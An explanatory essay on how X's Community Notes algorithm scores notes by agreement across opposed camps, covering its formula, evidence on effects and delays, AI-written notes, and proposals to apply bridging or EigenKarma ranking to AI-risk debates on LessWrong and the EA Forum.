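Here μ is an overall mean, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and iₙ is how helpful note n is to people in general. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

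The software adjusts all the terms until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible, which puts people who rate alike near each other on the line. No one specifies in advance what the line means or where anyone belongs on it. On X, the line roughly matches left and right in politics.

Community Notes judges a note by iₙ alone, whereas a film recommender could use the whole formula to predict what each person will like. The product of the positions accounts for support that came from one side, so iₙ leaves that support out. A note appears if iₙ is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds, though X's full system adds further checks.

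In an example with invented numbers, 100 people rate two notes on a post about AI. Eighty are worried about AI risk and 20 are sceptical. To keep the arithmetic simple, the worried raters are at +1 on the line, the sceptics are at −1, everyone is equally generous (iᵤ = 0) and the overall mean is 0.2.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Worried raters who find it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Sceptics who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
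| Helpful minus unhelpful ratings | 74 − 26 = +48 | 70 − 30 = +40 |
| Note's position, fₙ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's own term, iₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Appears on the post | No | Yes |

The first note wins a simple count because the larger camp rates it highly. The formula predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 from a worried rater and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 from a sceptic, which matches the ratings. The second note's ratings can be explained without a position term, so the note's own term accounts for all of its support.

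In this simplified version, iₙ is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the overall mean. Both camps count equally, whatever their size, so one sceptic has as much influence as four worried raters. On LessWrong, by contrast, a vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, whichever side the voter is on.

The software also has to score notes that only one camp has rated. If no sceptic rated the first note, its 90% approval could mean that the note is good or that it flatters the worried camp. The software divides the approval between these two explanations by penalising large values. The penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on fₙ (0.15 against 0.03), so five-sixths of the surplus approval goes to the note's position, fₙ. The note's own term, iₙ, gets only (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 6, or about 0.12. Unanimous approval from worried raters would raise it only to about 0.13, however many of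 them rated the note.

The 2022 version then repeated the calculation without raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. This rule and a similar one for people who had written poor notes removed about half of the raters. The 66% test counted only ratings from a note's first 48 hours, before X published any rating data, so that people couldn't pass it by copying others.

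This filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude someone who is right when both camps are wrong. *Community Notes by X*, a LessWrong explanation of the algorithm, points out that it gives raters two conflicting tasks: stating their own opinion and predicting the group's.

### Effects on readers

The notes seem to change what people share. Twitter randomly chose which users saw notes, and those who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it.

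It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from looking for agreement across camps. In a December 2021 survey, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. Users who saw notes chosen by a simple supermajority, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", were 22% less likely to agree. But Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, had used this survey to choose among several methods, and the winner of such a comparison often looks better than it is. In a second survey the following April, the new method's notes made users about 26% less likely to agree. That survey also included notes slightly too weak for public display, which could explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

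The new method made the notes more appealing to Republicans, who trusted them less. Compared with the alternatives, Republicans rated its choices about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes in the second survey helpful.

The calculation doesn't check whether a note is true, and Wojcik and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy. Many notes correct claims that raters can check against a published source, but a note saying that machines will or won't escape human control would have no such source to cite.

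### Late notes and missing notes

Most notes appear after much of a post's spread has already happened. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while the average post gets half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts happen before a note with the median delay appears. A note that cut the remaining reposts by 30% would reduce the total by only about 4%. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives a median delay of 15.3 hours but a mean of 65.7 hours, because some notes take many days.

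Delay matters less for AI risk, where people still argue over posts from years ago. The larger problem for a forum would be that few notes are ever shown. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) follows 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. Only 10.0% ever appeared, and 30.2% of those later disappeared, leaving 7% of the total. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024.

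Many of the missing notes presumably deserved to fail. But *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) finds that contributors concentrate on a small share of the content, so many others may lack enough ratings or a wide enough range of raters. Notes in less common languages do worse, which fits this explanation. *Community Notes* (2025) compares languages and reports that raters find an average of 10.9% of notes helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but 7.3% in languages with 100 to 999. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of health notes never left the "needs more ratings" stage.

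Political disagreement can also block a well-supported note. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claims. People and AI programs both submitted corrections, but none passed the rating process.

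Organised groups can exploit the requirement for agreement across camps, because one side can keep a note hidden by withholding its agreement. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a displayed note that lost its status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its subscribers to rate it unhelpful.

### AI writers and new platforms

X has let AI programs propose notes through a public interface since September 2025, though people still rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that one program, X's own Community Writer, now produces 52% of the notes that raters select for display.

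In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But only 13% of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18% of the human ones.

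The AI notes usually arrived later, partly because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

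Ratings are also scarce for "collaborative notes", which X introduced in February 2026. An AI model drafts these notes and revises them in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions. Feedback generally improved the notes, but they appeared less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

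AI can therefore supply plenty of carefully worded notes but not the agreement needed to display them. It also gives whoever runs the AI writers more influence over which notes people can choose from. DiResta reports that X runs the six that dominate the system. The team behind Community Notes belongs to SpaceXAI, an AI developer, so its program could draft notes on posts about the dangers of its own industry.

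Meta also uses notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta, *Community Notes*), and TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tested versions. In the United States, Meta's notes replaced its outside fact-checking programme. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote since that change, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that amateur note writers behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

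Some notes may be useful more than once. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them. Nearly half of the matching posts appeared after the note existed. Arguments about AI risk also recur, so a forum could attach a reply that both camps had found useful whenever the same argument came up. People would need to check the matches, since about 27% of those made by Arora and colleagues' software were wrong.

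### Worried readers and sceptics

Ranking by agreement across camps would help most with contributions that don't require either side to give up its conclusion, such as a correction about how developers train a model, a fair summary of an opponent's argument, or a test result that both sides had agreed in advance would matter. Under a simple vote count, such comments compete with ones that please the majority. Politically mixed groups wrote better Wikipedia articles, which gives some reason to think material acceptable to both sides is worth finding.

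LessWrong already collects suitable data, because its readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is worth having. The site could use the agreement votes to estimate readers' views on AI risk, and then check whether a comment's overall votes came from both sides. For instance, Nora Belrose's comment defending her essay earned karma although readers strongly disagreed with it. The totals don't show whether readers worried about AI risk valued a comment they thought was wrong or whether a few sceptics supplied most of the karma.

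The same method could hide a correct claim. Suppose an argument that AI will escape control is sound, and 95% of worried readers find it helpful but only 15% of sceptics do. With the invented mean of 0.2, its score is 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35, so it stays hidden. A sound argument that the danger is small would also stay hidden if worried readers rejected it. The formula scores both as it would a popular slogan, because its only input is who found them helpful. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that in an extreme case their system might identify good notes only on trivial topics, although they had seen it produce good ones on contentious subjects.

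A forum could reduce this danger by showing agreement across camps as a label or an optional way to sort comments. X has to be cautious about which notes it shows because it puts them directly under other people's posts, but a forum can leave a comment visible where it is even if it doesn't win over both sides.

Finding enough raters from both camps would be harder. The 2022 model used 124,241 ratings from 3,261 people, which a large forum might be able to match. But if only four sceptics remain to rate the second note in the example, each controls an eighth of its score. The note scores 0.53 and appears if three of them find it helpful, but scores 0.28 and doesn't appear if only one does. When most sceptics have left a forum, the few who stayed would have a veto, and some might use it strategically.

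If all the sceptics of AI risk left, the software would still find a dividing line, because it uses whatever disagreement best separates the people who remain. On a forum about AI safety, that might be the disagreement between those who want to pause AI development and those who put their hopes in technical research. A comment that both groups liked would appear to have support across camps, even though everyone who rated it was worried about AI.

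The line can mislead even with sceptics present, because the main division on a forum that covers many subjects might have nothing to do with AI. Using only votes on AI risk would help, but would leave fewer ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X still uses a single line and expects to add more as its data grow.

### Proposals on the forums

In the discussion of *Community Notes by X*, one LessWrong user suggested running a simple version on the site's comments. Each comment would get an "orange" and a "blue" score, one from each camp, and readers could choose to sort comments by the lower of the two. In the example above, the first note would have net scores of +64 and −16, while the second would have +32 and +8, so the second would rank higher.

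The explanation's author wanted to use the algorithm to study LessWrong's divisions before changing how the site ranks comments, and thought there was about a 70% chance that the main division would have a reasonably clear meaning. Another commenter planned to use the explanation for AI-Plans, a site on AI alignment. Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have published a trial of the algorithm.

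Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built a working prototype of a different scheme, EigenKarma, and tested it in a few communities in early 2023. Each reader sees a score based on the people they trust, instead of one public score. Upvoting someone's work adds a little trust in that person, and some of that trust passes on to the people they have upvoted. Votes from strangers or bots, however many, would not change the scores seen by a reader who trusts none of them.

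For a disputed comment, this does the opposite of Community Notes. If each reader in the example trusts everyone in their own camp equally and nobody in the other, a worried reader would see 72 upvotes on the first note and 56 on the second, while a sceptic would see 2 and 14. Sceptics could find each other's work even on a forum where the majority ignored it, which neither karma nor Community Notes allows. But each camp would see its own favourites at the top.

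EA Forum users raised this objection when the developers presented the scheme there. They also worried that a site would silence dissent if it ranked everyone's page by its moderators' trust, and that newcomers whom nobody trusted yet would go unseen. One commenter replied that the scheme would create bubbles only if a site used it to filter content by default, not if it just displayed the scores beside usernames. Privacy was another problem because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. A LessWrong user who had hoped to improve EigenKarma later described it as basically abandoned.
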